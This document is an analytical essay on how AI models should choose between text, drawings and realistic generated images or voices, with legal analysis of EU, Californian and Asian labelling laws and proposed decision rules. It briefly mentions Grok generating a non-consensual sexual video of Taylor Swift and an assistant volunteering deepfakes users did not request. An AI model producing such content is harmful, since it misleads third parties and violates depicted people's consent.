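An assistant's realistic output should always carry both a C2PA record and a hidden watermark, because adding them takes little work and does little harm to the picture. Marking makes a realistic picture safer, but not as safe as a diagram, because the protection depends on software and platforms that the assistant's developer mostly doesn't control.

Marking can reasonably be the deciding reason to produce realistic output when realism is useful and mistaking the output for real would do little harm. Someone choosing a sofa may need a lifelike picture of the green one in their living room. If they forward it to a friend and the mark gets lost, the worst likely outcome is that the friend thinks they have already bought the sofa, and a visible label would make that mistake less likely.

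Marking does much less to justify a lifelike picture of the flooded high street when a map would have answered the question. Viewers can recognize a drawing without a detector, even in a screenshot, although someone could still turn it into a realistic image. Hidden marks also do little to justify inventing a scene involving a real person, because some viewers will never see a label and others will be influenced despite it.

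Agents can do better than ordinary chats, because an agent that posts a picture it has just generated doesn't need to detect that the picture is synthetic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require people to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead viewers. An agent that runs a shop's account could make that disclosure whenever it posts such a picture and upload the original file with its provenance record intact. That wouldn't help anyone who later received a screenshot, but the shop's followers would at least see a label.

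## What does the law require when an assistant generates realistic media?

Since August 2, 2026, both the European Union and California have required generated images to be marked. OpenAI and Google were already marking theirs before any law required it. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider is a company that offers an AI system under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, such as a shop that has ChatGPT write its advertisements.

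Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can read, and make sure people can detect that the output is artificial. They must also design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must do the same for AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

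The marking duty depends little on realism. A provider must mark a cartoon of a flood as well as a lifelike picture of one, and it must also mark a long written answer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt computer code, single words and icon-sized graphics, but not ordinary drawings.

Standard editing is also exempt. The guidelines' examples include removing red-eye and converting a black-and-white picture to colour. Inserting an object that changes a picture's meaning goes beyond standard editing, and so does altering a person's body shape or skin colour. An edit can therefore lose the exemption through a change the user didn't request. If someone asks for a sharper portrait and the model also lightens the subject's skin, as the editing models in Seo and colleagues' tests often did, the provider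 has to mark the result.

### When is a picture legally a deepfake?

Realism matters much more to the deployer's duty. The AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that someone is likely to mistake for something "authentic or truthful".

The European Commission's guidelines interpret "existing" in the EU's definition of a deepfake to include anything that could plausibly exist, leaving out only subjects such as dragons or elephants driving cars. On that reading, a lifelike picture of a village that an assistant made up can be a deepfake, just like a fake picture of a real village. This stretches the wording of the law quite far, because "existing" seems to leave out invented people and streets. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle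 the question.

A highly photorealistic picture is more likely to count as a deepfake, but photorealism isn't enough on its own. The deployer has to consider whether the picture could mislead the people likely to see it, including children and others who may be easier to fool. It doesn't matter whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone.

The guidelines list an AI-generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event as an example of something that isn't a deepfake. So a deployer usually won't have to label a scene its assistant draws, but may have to label a lifelike version.

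Context can also keep a realistic picture outside the definition. In another of the guidelines' examples, a television presenter walks through mountains while an AI-altered background shows how far the glaciers have retreated. This isn't a deepfake, presumably because viewers understand they are watching an illustration. Much the same reasoning applies to a lifelike picture of a flooded high street that appears directly below the question "what would happen if the river rose by two metres?"

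Under the guidelines, a picture is judged by the audience its deployer could reasonably foresee, and the deployer doesn't have to consider how other people might later pass it on. So the risk that someone forwards the picture without the question may not count.

A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose them, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A lifelike illustration in an answer to a factual question probably wouldn't qualify, because under the guidelines the ordinary rule applies whenever a deepfake is partly informative.

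### A private user and an unrequested picture

The person who asked about the river was at home and asked out of curiosity, and the assistant replied with a lifelike picture they hadn't requested. The provider must put a machine-readable mark in the picture and provide a way to detect it, but nobody has to add a visible label.

The visible label is the deployer's responsibility, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the exclusion covers even a private person who makes a deepfake and spreads it on social media. It must therefore also cover someone who received a deepfake without asking for it. A private user who forwards such a picture to a relative doesn't have to label it, and neither does the relative.

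The social platform isn't a deployer either if it only distributes what other people made. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't require them to. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services pose to society, and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way they may do so.

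The provider arguably becomes the deployer when its assistant chooses the format. Under the guidelines, a deployer is responsible for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, including its outputs. One company can be both provider and deployer. If nobody asked for a lifelike picture, the company that trained the assistant to offer one seems more responsible for it than the user does.

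But the guidelines' example of a company with both roles is one that builds a system in-house and uses it to make deepfakes, which isn't much like a chatbot answering a member of the public. The more natural reading is that OpenAI is only the provider of ChatGPT, so no one has to add a visible label.

The gap is fairly harmless when someone asks for a fake, such as a comic picture of their family for a Christmas card, because they know it is fake and can explain that to anyone who receives the card. The gap is harder to defend when the assistant chose to make the picture realistic, since the user may not have thought about how it will look to other people.

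### When the user is a business

A business has to label deepfakes even if the assistant chose to make them. For example, a shop owner might ask an agent for "a post about the spring sale" and get one with a lifelike photograph of customers who don't exist. The owner decided to use the agent and what to use it for, which is enough to make them a deployer. The European Commission states that a deployer doesn't need technical control over the system.

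So the owner may have a legal duty to label a picture they didn't request and perhaps haven't looked at. They can't rely on the provider's hidden marks, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. If the agent had drawn a cartoon instead, the owner would probably have had no duty to label it.

Under the guidelines, a generated picture that makes an advertised product look better than it is can be a deepfake. A picture of a real product against a generated background usually isn't, as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the product.

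The owner might have avoided being a deployer by hiring an advertising agency instead. A company that has no say over whether or how its agency uses AI isn't a deployer, and the agency would be responsible for any deepfakes it made.

| What happens | Who must add the hidden mark | Who must add a visible label in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A private user receives an unrequested lifelike picture | Provider | Nobody |
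| The same user posts it on a personal account | Provider, when generating it | Nobody |
| An employee receives one while working | Provider | The employer, if the picture is a deepfake |
| A shop's agent posts one in an advertisement | Provider | The shop, if the picture is a deepfake |
| A shop's agent posts an obvious cartoon | Provider | Usually nobody |

The employer is responsible in the third row because employees who follow a company's instructions aren't separate deployers. If an office worker asks a factual question and the assistant chooses to answer with a deepfake, the employer could therefore have to label it. The picture often won't count as a deepfake, because the worker knows an AI made it, but the employer would have to consider who else might see it.

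### Agents that speak

A restaurant worker who answers a call from an AI agent has more protection than a relative who receives a generated picture. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers must design agents to disclose, by the start of the conversation, that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. This applies even when a private user sent the agent, because the duty belongs to the provider.

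The provider can omit the disclosure only if it is obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI. A robotic voice might meet that test, but a voice that many listeners take for human would not. Realism therefore affects whether the provider must disclose the AI, but it has almost no effect on whether pictures must be marked.

It is less clear whether a humanlike voice that copies nobody is also a deepfake. The guidelines count realistic artificial personas as "persons", which suggests that such a voice could be one. But they exclude voices for fictional characters in audiobooks when listeners aren't deceived about who is narrating. An agent that introduces itself as an AI has a good argument for similar treatment.

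### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 doesn't specify a marking technique, but *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) does. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the Commission has approved it. Signatories agree to use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for images, video and audio that people can share online, because no single technique is yet good enough. They must also provide a free detection tool, though companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who use it very heavily.

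The code's measures for deployers cover labels that people can see or hear. A deployer that signs the code must mark a deepfake with an icon containing the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, placed where people will notice it without clicking anything. A video needs the label at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that some screenshots and clips will include it. An audio deepfake must begin with a short spoken disclaimer.

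The code by Bontcheva and colleagues encourages but does not require providers to offer a button or setting that lets users add a visible label "at their own discretion". A provider can therefore follow the code in full and still send out realistic images that users didn't ask for, with no visible label.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 103 signatories of the provider section, according to the European Commission's list (2026), last updated on November 18. xAI, the company behind Grok, isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, but they have to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from regulators.

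Google's Karen Massin warns in Japan Today's *Made by AI?* that too many "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" would make it harder for people to get clear context. This is a reasonable objection to labelling everything, and also a reason for assistants to produce fewer pictures that need a label.

### The grace period has ended

The EU's marking and detection duties now apply to both old and new assistants, because the grace period for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 ended on December 2. The other duties had no grace period. Since August 2, providers have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and deployers have had to label deepfakes. Nobody has to label content from before that date.

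The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the European Commission says its AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model. ChatGPT and Gemini are examples.

### California

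California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users and are available to the public in the state. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so the choice of format matters more to a provider than it does in the EU. Its requirements apply equally to realistic and unrealistic media, including cartoons.

The law requires every covered image, video or audio clip to contain a hidden mark, called a "latent disclosure". The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. The provider must also offer a free public tool that can detect its own marks.

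Under California law, a visible label is a "manifest disclosure", and the company only has to offer users the option of including one. The person with the unrequested flood picture would have to be offered a label but could decline it. Neither California nor the EU requires the private user to label the picture or the provider to add a visible label on its own initiative.

Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. California's legislature later extended the law to large online platforms. From January 2027, they must check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and tell users when it shows that something is AI-generated. This should help the relative's neighbours more than the EU's encouragement of platforms does, if the data is still in the file.

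### China, India and South Korea

The labelling rules in these three countries make the company that runs the generator more responsible for visible labels. They also depend more on whether the output could be mistaken for real.

China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. They require hidden labels in the metadata of generated files, and visible or audible labels on several kinds of content that could confuse the public, including synthetic voices, generated faces and realistic scenes. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks, but it must first tell the user that they are responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record. People who publish generated content must declare it. This reverses the European arrangement for an unrequested lifelike picture, because the provider includes the visible label unless the user asks it not to.

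India's February 2026 amendment to its rules for online services covers audio and visual content that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real person or event. Services that offer tools for making such content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata where technically feasible. Large social media companies must also ask users to declare such content when they upload it.

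South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to indicate that generated output comes from AI. For sound, images and video that are difficult to distinguish from reality, a stricter rule requires companies to disclose this in a way users can clearly recognise. A drawing would normally fall under the general rule and a lifelike picture under the stricter one. As in the EU, artistic works can carry a less intrusive notice.

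A visible label on the file would help the relative more than a notice in the chat, which the user might not pass on. But all three countries at least place a duty on the party whose model made the choice.

### Intimate images, faces and voices

Marking isn't enough for some content. An amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and the ban has applied since December 2, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent.

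The consent must come from the person depicted. If Grok produced its video of Taylor Swift undressing in the EU today, a user's choice of "Spicy" from a menu wouldn't count as her consent. The ban applies to offering such a system as well as using it, so responsibility doesn't fall on the user alone. Breaches of the Act's bans carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an unofficial guide to this part of the law.

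The ban covers only "realistic" material, so a crude cartoon of the same scene may fall outside it. The cartoon could still be abusive, and other laws might well apply.

The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including generated images that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from authentic ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Realism is again part of the definition, but the crime is publishing the image, so the Act gives an assistant's developer less direct responsibility than the EU's ban does.

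Laws on likeness and voice vary widely, and many predate generative AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, one of the clearest examples, protects a person's voice, including simulations of it, against unauthorised commercial use. It also allows claims against companies that supply a tool whose primary purpose is to imitate people without permission. A general assistant wouldn't usually meet that description, even if it accidentally copied someone's voice, as GPT-4o did in testing.

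Bontcheva and colleagues point out that labelling a deepfake doesn't remove the need for the depicted person's consent where other laws require it. If an agent puts a local celebrity's face in a shop's advertisement without permission, the shop's owner could face a claim for damages even if the picture is properly labelled.

### Does any law favour a plainer format?

None of these laws requires an assistant to use a map instead of a realistic image when a map would be enough. The bans on intimate material come closest, but they prohibit particular content and don't cover the choice between a diagram and a realistic image of a flood.

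Labelling duties can still make a plainer format more attractive, but in the EU the incentive mostly falls on someone who may not be choosing the format. OpenAI must mark both cartoons and lifelike pictures, so it gains almost nothing legally if ChatGPT draws a cartoon. The shop owner does gain, since a cartoon usually needs no visible label, but may have left the choice to the agent. An owner who knows this can instruct the agent to use drawings or the shop's own photographs. A private user has no labelling duty, and so no legal reason to give such an instruction.

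## What rule should govern the choice of format?

The law leaves the choice of format open, so an assistant's developer has to make it. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write a behaviour specification at all.

### Four candidate rules

A developer could tell the assistant to generate whatever seems most helpful. Someone learning a handstand would then get pictures without having to ask. But this rule considers only the user, and not people who see the output later, such as a relative who is sent a generated image of a flooded high street. The assistant can't easily predict these effects because, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out, a model rarely knows what the user will do with its output.

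The developer could instead allow realistic media only on request. This rule is easy to follow and check, and most people lose little by it, because the assistant can still use diagrams, drawings and genuine photographs. But deciding what counts as a request is difficult. Someone who uploads a photo of a living room and asks which other sofa colours would work has arguably asked to see them. Someone who tells an agent to phone a restaurant has implicitly asked it to use a voice. The rule also doesn't settle which of the allowed formats the assistant should choose.

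Asking first leaves the decision with the user but causes a delay. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", and "would you like a picture?" will often be one. People who see the same question every day also tend to stop reading it. Asking the user also doesn't settle whether the relative consents, since the user can't consent on the relative's behalf.

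The remaining candidate rule is to choose the least risky format that meets the user's need. This rule can allow a realistic image of a green sofa but favour a map over a realistic image of a flood. However, the assistant has to judge both how useful each format is and how much harm it might do, and it may misjudge either.

### The rule in symbols

Let F be the set of formats the assistant could use for a particular reply. For each format f, V(f) is its value to the user, including any loss from waiting, and H(f) is its expected harm to the user and everyone else. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, added up over all the outcomes:

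H(f) = Σ pᵢ(f) · sᵢ

The assistant first finds the set A of adequate formats, whose value reaches a threshold T, and then picks the one with the lowest expected harm:

A = {f in F : V(f) ≥ T}, and the choice is the f in A that minimises H(f).

If two formats tie on harm, it picks the more valuable one. This can be called the threshold rule.

The obvious alternative, which can be called the trade-off rule, is to pick the format that maximises

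V(f) − λH(f),

where λ says how heavily harm counts against value.

The trade-off rule lets a big enough benefit to the user outweigh almost any harm to strangers. Under the threshold rule, once several formats serve the user well enough, making the user slightly happier can't justify extra risk to anyone else. That is attractive when the strangers never chose to use an assistant, but it also means the assistant may give up a lot of value to avoid a tiny harm.

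### Last night's flood

Suppose a user types, "What did last night's flood in our town look like?" The assistant has read news reports of how far the water came. The numbers below are invented. They use a scale where 100 is a perfect answer, and λ is 0.5.

| Format | Value | Expected harm | Value minus half the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 45 | 1 | 44.5 |
| Map | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| Credited news photo | 90 | 4 | 88 |
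| Drawing | 62 | 6 | 59 |
| Generated photo | 75 | 16 | 67 |

The 16 for the generated photo could be the sum of two risks. A 40% chance that someone takes it for a record of the night, with a harm of 30, would contribute 12, and a 20% chance that an invented detail leads to a bad decision, with a harm of 20, would add 4.

With a threshold of 60, every format except text is adequate, and the assistant picks the map because its expected harm is lowest. Under the trade-off rule, it picks the news photo. The trade-off rule does better here because the user asked what the flood looked like, and a real photograph shows that, though its expected harm is two points higher than the map's.

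Now suppose the assistant can't find a news photo. It still picks the map under the threshold rule, but it generates a photo under the trade-off rule. The threshold rule seems better this time, since the generated photo would show a night the image model has no information about. A developer could fix the trade-off rule by setting λ above 1, which would make the assistant pick the map, but has no obvious way to know in advance that 1 is the right cutoff.

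Setting T relative to the best format available can repair the threshold rule, because a format is adequate if a richer one would add little. If "little" means 15 points, the rule seems to give the right answer both with and without a news photo. When there is a news photo, the threshold is 75, only the two photographs reach it, and the assistant picks the real one. Without a news photo, the threshold drops to 60 and the assistant picks the map.

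The repair creates another problem. Suppose there is no news photo, but the assistant can also generate a video with a value of 92 and an expected harm of 40. The threshold rises to 77, and only the video reaches it. Adding a high-value but risky option therefore makes the assistant switch from the safest adequate format to the most dangerous one, and better video generators would make this more common.

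The rule therefore needs a fallback for cases where the only adequate formats are generated ones that someone could mistake for a record of a real event or person. The assistant should then answer in the best plain format and offer the realistic one. In this case, it would show the map, explain that it found no photographs, and make the video only if the user asks for it.

### What is an invented picture worth?

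This example depends heavily on the 75 for the generated photo. A developer might get such a number from human raters, who liked illustrated pages in Google's study. But the user wanted to know what happened last night. Once they know that the model invented the water level, the parked cars and the light, they can learn almost nothing from the picture that wasn't in the news reports.

If the generated photo is worth 35 to someone who knows how it was made, the assistant would no longer choose it under the trade-off rule. With no news photo available, it would choose the map under either rule. The same correction would lower the value of the video, and the backstop would rarely be needed.

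How a developer measures value may therefore matter more than which formula it uses. If people rate a picture before they learn that it is generated, the developer counts their mistake as a benefit. Correcting for this changes the rating of the sofa picture very little, because the user already knows that nobody has photographed a green sofa in their living room.

### Is "adequate" too vague?

In practice, an assistant answering a question about a flood will rely on a rough sense of what is good enough, not a calculation, and two reasonable people could disagree about that. OpenAI's Model Spec has a useful test for rules. A reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. The word "adequate" would need further guidance to pass this test.

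OpenAI's usual remedy is to add short examples near a difficult boundary, which is a good one if the examples are difficult. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. "Is 897 prime?" would be a poor example for the same reason. The following might be more useful.

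| Request | Reasonable choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I do a handstand?" | Text with drawings of each position | A lifelike gymnast would add little |
| A photo of a room and "which sofa colours would work here?" | A realistic edit | The look of the room is the point, and a mistake does little harm |
| "What was a Roman market like?" | Text and a drawing | Nobody would think a lifelike picture was a photograph of Rome, but they might trust its details |
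| "What did San Francisco look like after the 1906 earthquake?" | A credited photograph | Real ones exist, and a generated one could pass for them |
| "What does a melanoma look like?" | Credited medical photographs | A drawing may be too crude, and an invented skin cancer could mislead someone about their own skin |

The two historical requests look alike, but they have different answers because cameras existed in 1906. The melanoma request is the hardest case because the user needs realism. They need it for accuracy, though, and a generated image can be perfectly realistic and still medically wrong.

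Some cases will remain unclear. When the assistant is unsure about a request, a sensible fallback is the rule that it should not generate anything that could pass for a recording unless the user has asked for it.

### Is this paternalistic?

This rule applies only when the user hasn't chosen a format. A user might reasonably prefer a lifelike picture of the flood and resent an assistant that decided a map was good enough. Refusing to make the picture, or making the user argue for it, would be paternalistic, so the assistant should produce a realistic version when asked, unless the content is harmful for some other reason.

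The newest Model Spec, from October 2026, warns about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as a decision the user has made. This counts against quietly returning a cartoon when someone asked for a photograph, and equally against adding a photograph because the assistant has decided the user would enjoy it.

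The objection of paternalism also applies to only part of H(f). Adults can accept risks to themselves, so if a lifelike picture could mislead only the person who wants it, the assistant has little reason not to make it. But avoiding harm to the neighbours isn't paternalistic towards the user. A developer could therefore give more weight to harm to other people than to harm the user would knowingly accept.

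### What OpenAI's Model Spec implies

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the levels of authority for instructions in the company's Model Spec, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Neither users nor developers can override a root or system rule. Defaults rank below those rules. OpenAI describes them as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and it includes format among the things people can change.

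A hint can override OpenAI's guideline-level defaults, such as tone, but only an explicit instruction can override its user-level defaults, such as truthfulness, because OpenAI doesn't want those to drift "based on vibes".

The threshold rule would probably have to be split between a guideline and a user-level default. Choosing a diagram over a paragraph is a matter of style, so it can be a guideline that a hint from the user is enough to change. Whether a picture could pass for a record of a real event is closer to a matter of truthfulness. If realism were only a guideline, a user who wrote "make it more vivid" might get a fake photograph of the flood. With a user-level default, the user would have to say they wanted something photographic. Realism shouldn't be governed by a root rule, since people who want realistic pictures in every answer should be able to get them.

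The Model Spec's guidance for agents comes closest to the threshold rule. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that an agent should act within an agreed scope of autonomy, like a consultant who has settled the permitted actions, subgoals and costs with a client. Another principle covers side effects, and its considerations include keeping actions proportionate to the objective, preferring reversible approaches and avoiding bad surprises. This resembles the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Applied to format, it would mean using no more realism than the answer needs.

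OpenAI's side-effects principle gives only limited guidance here, for two reasons. First, OpenAI wrote it for actions with consequences in the world, and a picture in a chat is a borderline case, because the user can ignore it but nobody can take it back once it has been forwarded. Second, OpenAI wants the model to balance side effects against finishing the task quickly and well, which is closer to the trade-off rule.

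The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec offers support for both sides. It organises the document around five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Another value, care, means attending to the circumstances of the people affected. It is foreseeable that people will forward a striking picture, so the assistant should take the relative into account.

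OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style is now supposed to follow users' preferences more closely. OpenAI may therefore be reluctant to add a detailed rule about formats. Mowshowitz notes that the principle on side effects moved from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it.

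Two smaller provisions would help keep an assistant from breaking a format rule indirectly. Mowshowitz reports that the new version tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. An assistant that shouldn't choose realism on its own therefore shouldn't write a vague prompt that leaves the style to the image generator. OpenAI also recommended in 2025 that developers tell the assistant enough about each tool for it to judge the possible side effects. For an image tool, developers could mention that it produces lifelike pictures when the prompt doesn't specify a style.

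An assistant that has already decided to call an image generator can still use it to make something plainer, such as a diagram. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the image models the company released to developers on November 4 can also generate SVG files, which store a picture as lines and shapes.

None of these principles determines whether an assistant should show a flood as a map or as a lifelike depiction. OpenAI mentions that it has added rules for multimodal interactions, but its account of the defaults doesn't cover when an unrequested picture should look real. Adding such a rule to the Model Spec wouldn't guarantee that OpenAI's models follow it, since the company acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow the document.

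### What Anthropic's constitution implies

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than the Model Spec does. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution has no rule about when Claude should answer with text, a drawing or a realistic image, but several of its general principles apply.

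Anthropic treats an unhelpful answer as a real downside, even when there is good reason to accept it. An assistant that withheld drawings from someone learning a handstand because it assumed text is always safe would make the mistake Anthropic warns against. A format's low risk counts in its favor only if the format is adequate for the task.

The constitution also tells Claude to weigh harm to third parties and to society, including how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether they consented. People who receive a forwarded picture usually haven't consented, and a mistake that has spread through a neighbourhood is hard to reverse.

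Perhaps the most relevant principle is that Claude should hold what it does on its own initiative to a higher standard than what someone has instructed it to do. The higher standard clearly applies to a lifelike picture that nobody requested, so Claude could reasonably make a realistic image of a flood for a user who asked for one but decline to volunteer the same image.

Claude should also treat harm that it causes directly as worse than harm that comes about through other people's free choices, such as forwarding a picture. This weakens the case against the picture somewhat, though less than it would if the person forwarding it meant to deceive. A relative who thinks the photograph is genuine hasn't knowingly chosen to mislead anyone.

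Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and ask which response would be best for the whole group. This test is also useful for choosing a format. Of a thousand people who ask about last night's flood, most may be curious, some may be checking on a parent's house, and a few will post whatever they get. A generated picture that would be harmless for a curious user could still be a bad default, because others might rely on it or share it.

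### People who need pictures or speech

The value of a format depends on the user. For someone who can't read easily, a written answer may be worth almost nothing, however low its risk. The threshold rule then excludes text, so the assistant should use speech or pictures. A rule that always preferred text would fail these users, and so would a developer who set each format's value by averaging over people who read well.

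It may be unclear which format a user needs, and the assistant should not guess at a disability from someone's spelling. It is better to let the user choose a setting once, or to remember what they have said. Mowshowitz summarises the October 2026 Model Spec's new guidance on context and memory as saying that the model should adjust to information about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the current request. Someone who has asked for spoken answers should keep getting them, though perhaps not when they ask for a table to print.

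These users rarely need realism, but some may understand photographs more easily than drawings, and for them a credited photograph is normally the better choice. If none exists, as with a piece of furniture they haven't bought yet, a realistic generated image may be the least risky adequate format, in which case the rule permits it.

### Fiction and art

Suppose a novelist asks for "a picture of the village in chapter three after the dam breaks" without specifying a style. If every assistant responded with a soft watercolour, many people would end up with similar pictures, and some would never discover that they could have had something else. Any default has this drawback, including photorealism.

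Context settles many of these cases. If the novelist has spent an hour describing the book's photographic cover, they have already chosen realism, and the assistant should follow that choice. If they haven't indicated a preference, the assistant could make a painting, which often has as much artistic value as an imitation photograph, and mention that a photographic version is possible.

Fiction reduces the risk because the user knows the village is invented. The risk remains for people who see the picture elsewhere, especially if the village looks like a real one. The assistant could lower that risk while keeping the picture realistic, for instance by leaving out signs and landmarks that would tie the scene to a real place.

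### How often should the assistant ask?

Choosing a plain format by default avoids most questions, because the user can always ask for more. A small button beside the answer would offer a realistic picture without adding "If you want, I can make a realistic picture of this" to every reply. In March 2026 OpenAI changed one of its models specifically to reduce such "teaser-style phrasing", and gave "If you want…" as an example.

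Asking the user is worthwhile when the answer would change what the assistant does and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. The assistant should ask before putting an employee's face on a poster, because the face is hard to take back once the poster is up, but it needn't ask before adding a picture to a recipe. OpenAI set a similar rule in 2025 for instructions that a model finds in web pages and files. The model should ask for clarification when an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, and otherwise make its best guess and state the assumption clearly.

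### Speech

In voice mode, the open question is how human the voice should sound, and users often have no say in that. In June 2025, OpenAI updated its voice mode to add subtler intonation, realistic pauses and more expressive empathy and sarcasm. Many users probably welcomed the change, but it came with the update rather than at their request.

The threshold rule is fairly permissive for an assistant's voice. The user knows they are talking to an AI, so a natural voice is unlikely to deceive them, and a flat one may be tiring to listen to for an hour. A clear, pleasant voice that is recognisably synthetic might be adequate for directions or a recipe, but language learners also need to hear realistic rhythm.

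The assistant should never choose on its own to imitate a particular person's voice, whether the user's or that of someone they mentioned. A preset voice is adequate for almost any ordinary conversation, so an imitation adds risk for very little value. OpenAI's voice classifier for GPT-4o enforced much the same limit.

Recordings also need more care than live speech. If a user asks for a reminder to send to their brother and the assistant makes it as a recording, the brother may hear a lifelike voice with no sign of where it came from. A text message would usually be enough. If the user wants audio, the clip can open by saying that an AI made it.

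### Agents that publish or phone

When an agent acts in public, the benefit and the harm often go to different people. If the shop owner asks for a post about the spring sale, a lifelike photograph of a crowd of delighted customers might bring in more business than a picture of the stock, but any harm falls on shoppers who believe that the crowd was there. Under the trade-off rule, enough extra sales would justify misleading them. Under the threshold rule, the agent would use the shop's own photographs if they were good enough to advertise the sale, or a simple graphic with the prices if there were none.

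The backstop matters more for an agent than in a chat. If only a picture of invented customers would work, the agent should leave it in a draft and tell the owner what it shows. A draft is easy to change, so the agent doesn't need to ask about each format as it works. One question before publication is enough, and the owner can make it unnecessary with standing instructions, such as "use our product photos and never generate people".

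The Model Spec's principle on side effects is now at user level, so an owner could tell an agent to stop worrying about surprises, but the shoppers haven't agreed to anything. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although it made no practical difference to what users could already do, according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic AI model. A separate rule, still at root level, requires the model to treat its side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. So an agent shouldn't publish a fake crowd just because the account looks like a trial one.

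An agent booking a restaurant table should first check whether it needs to call. If the restaurant takes bookings online, a form is adequate and nobody has to wonder who is speaking. If the restaurant only takes calls, speech is the only adequate format. A worker in a noisy kitchen may need a clear, natural voice and might hang up on a robotic one. So the agent can reasonably sound human, as long as it doesn't copy a real person's voice and says at once that it is an AI and whom it is calling for. If it reaches an answering machine, it should begin the message with the same disclosure, because whoever plays the recording later can't ask who was speaking.

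## How could the rule be trained into an assistant?

No developer appears to have reported training an assistant to avoid realistic media that nobody requested. The closest known behaviour, ChatGPT's election cartoons, covers one subject and affects people who asked for a fake. OpenAI says in its account of implementing the Model Spec that different aspects of behaviour often need different training techniques, but it doesn't describe one for deciding when a picture should look real.

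A developer could build the training from methods that researchers have tested on similar problems. The most useful ones teach models when not to call a tool, or reward a milder answer over a refusal in safety training. Nobody has tested these methods together on the choice of format, so a design that combines them is only a proposal.

### Writing examples for the rule

The developer needs a written rule that a grader can apply, with examples of borderline cases. The Model Spec's examples usually include both a reply that follows the principle and one that breaks it. In one, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply starts on the plan, while the noncompliant reply starts with ethical questions.

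A training example about the choice of format could have a user ask how far floodwater would come up their front door. The assistant would follow the rule if it drew a diagram with the water level marked, and break it if it generated a lifelike picture of the house under water. The developer also needs an example of the opposite mistake, such as a film designer who asks for a photorealistic street and gets a sketch. Otherwise the model may learn that a plainer format is always better.

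### Matched prompts and paired replies

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) show how to build training data for a decision like this. They wanted models to learn when to call a tool, ask a follow-up question or admit that they can't answer. They started with questions that already had a correct tool call and used another model to write two variants of each. One variant left out a detail the tool requires, so the right reply was to ask for it. The other asked for something related that the tool couldn't provide.

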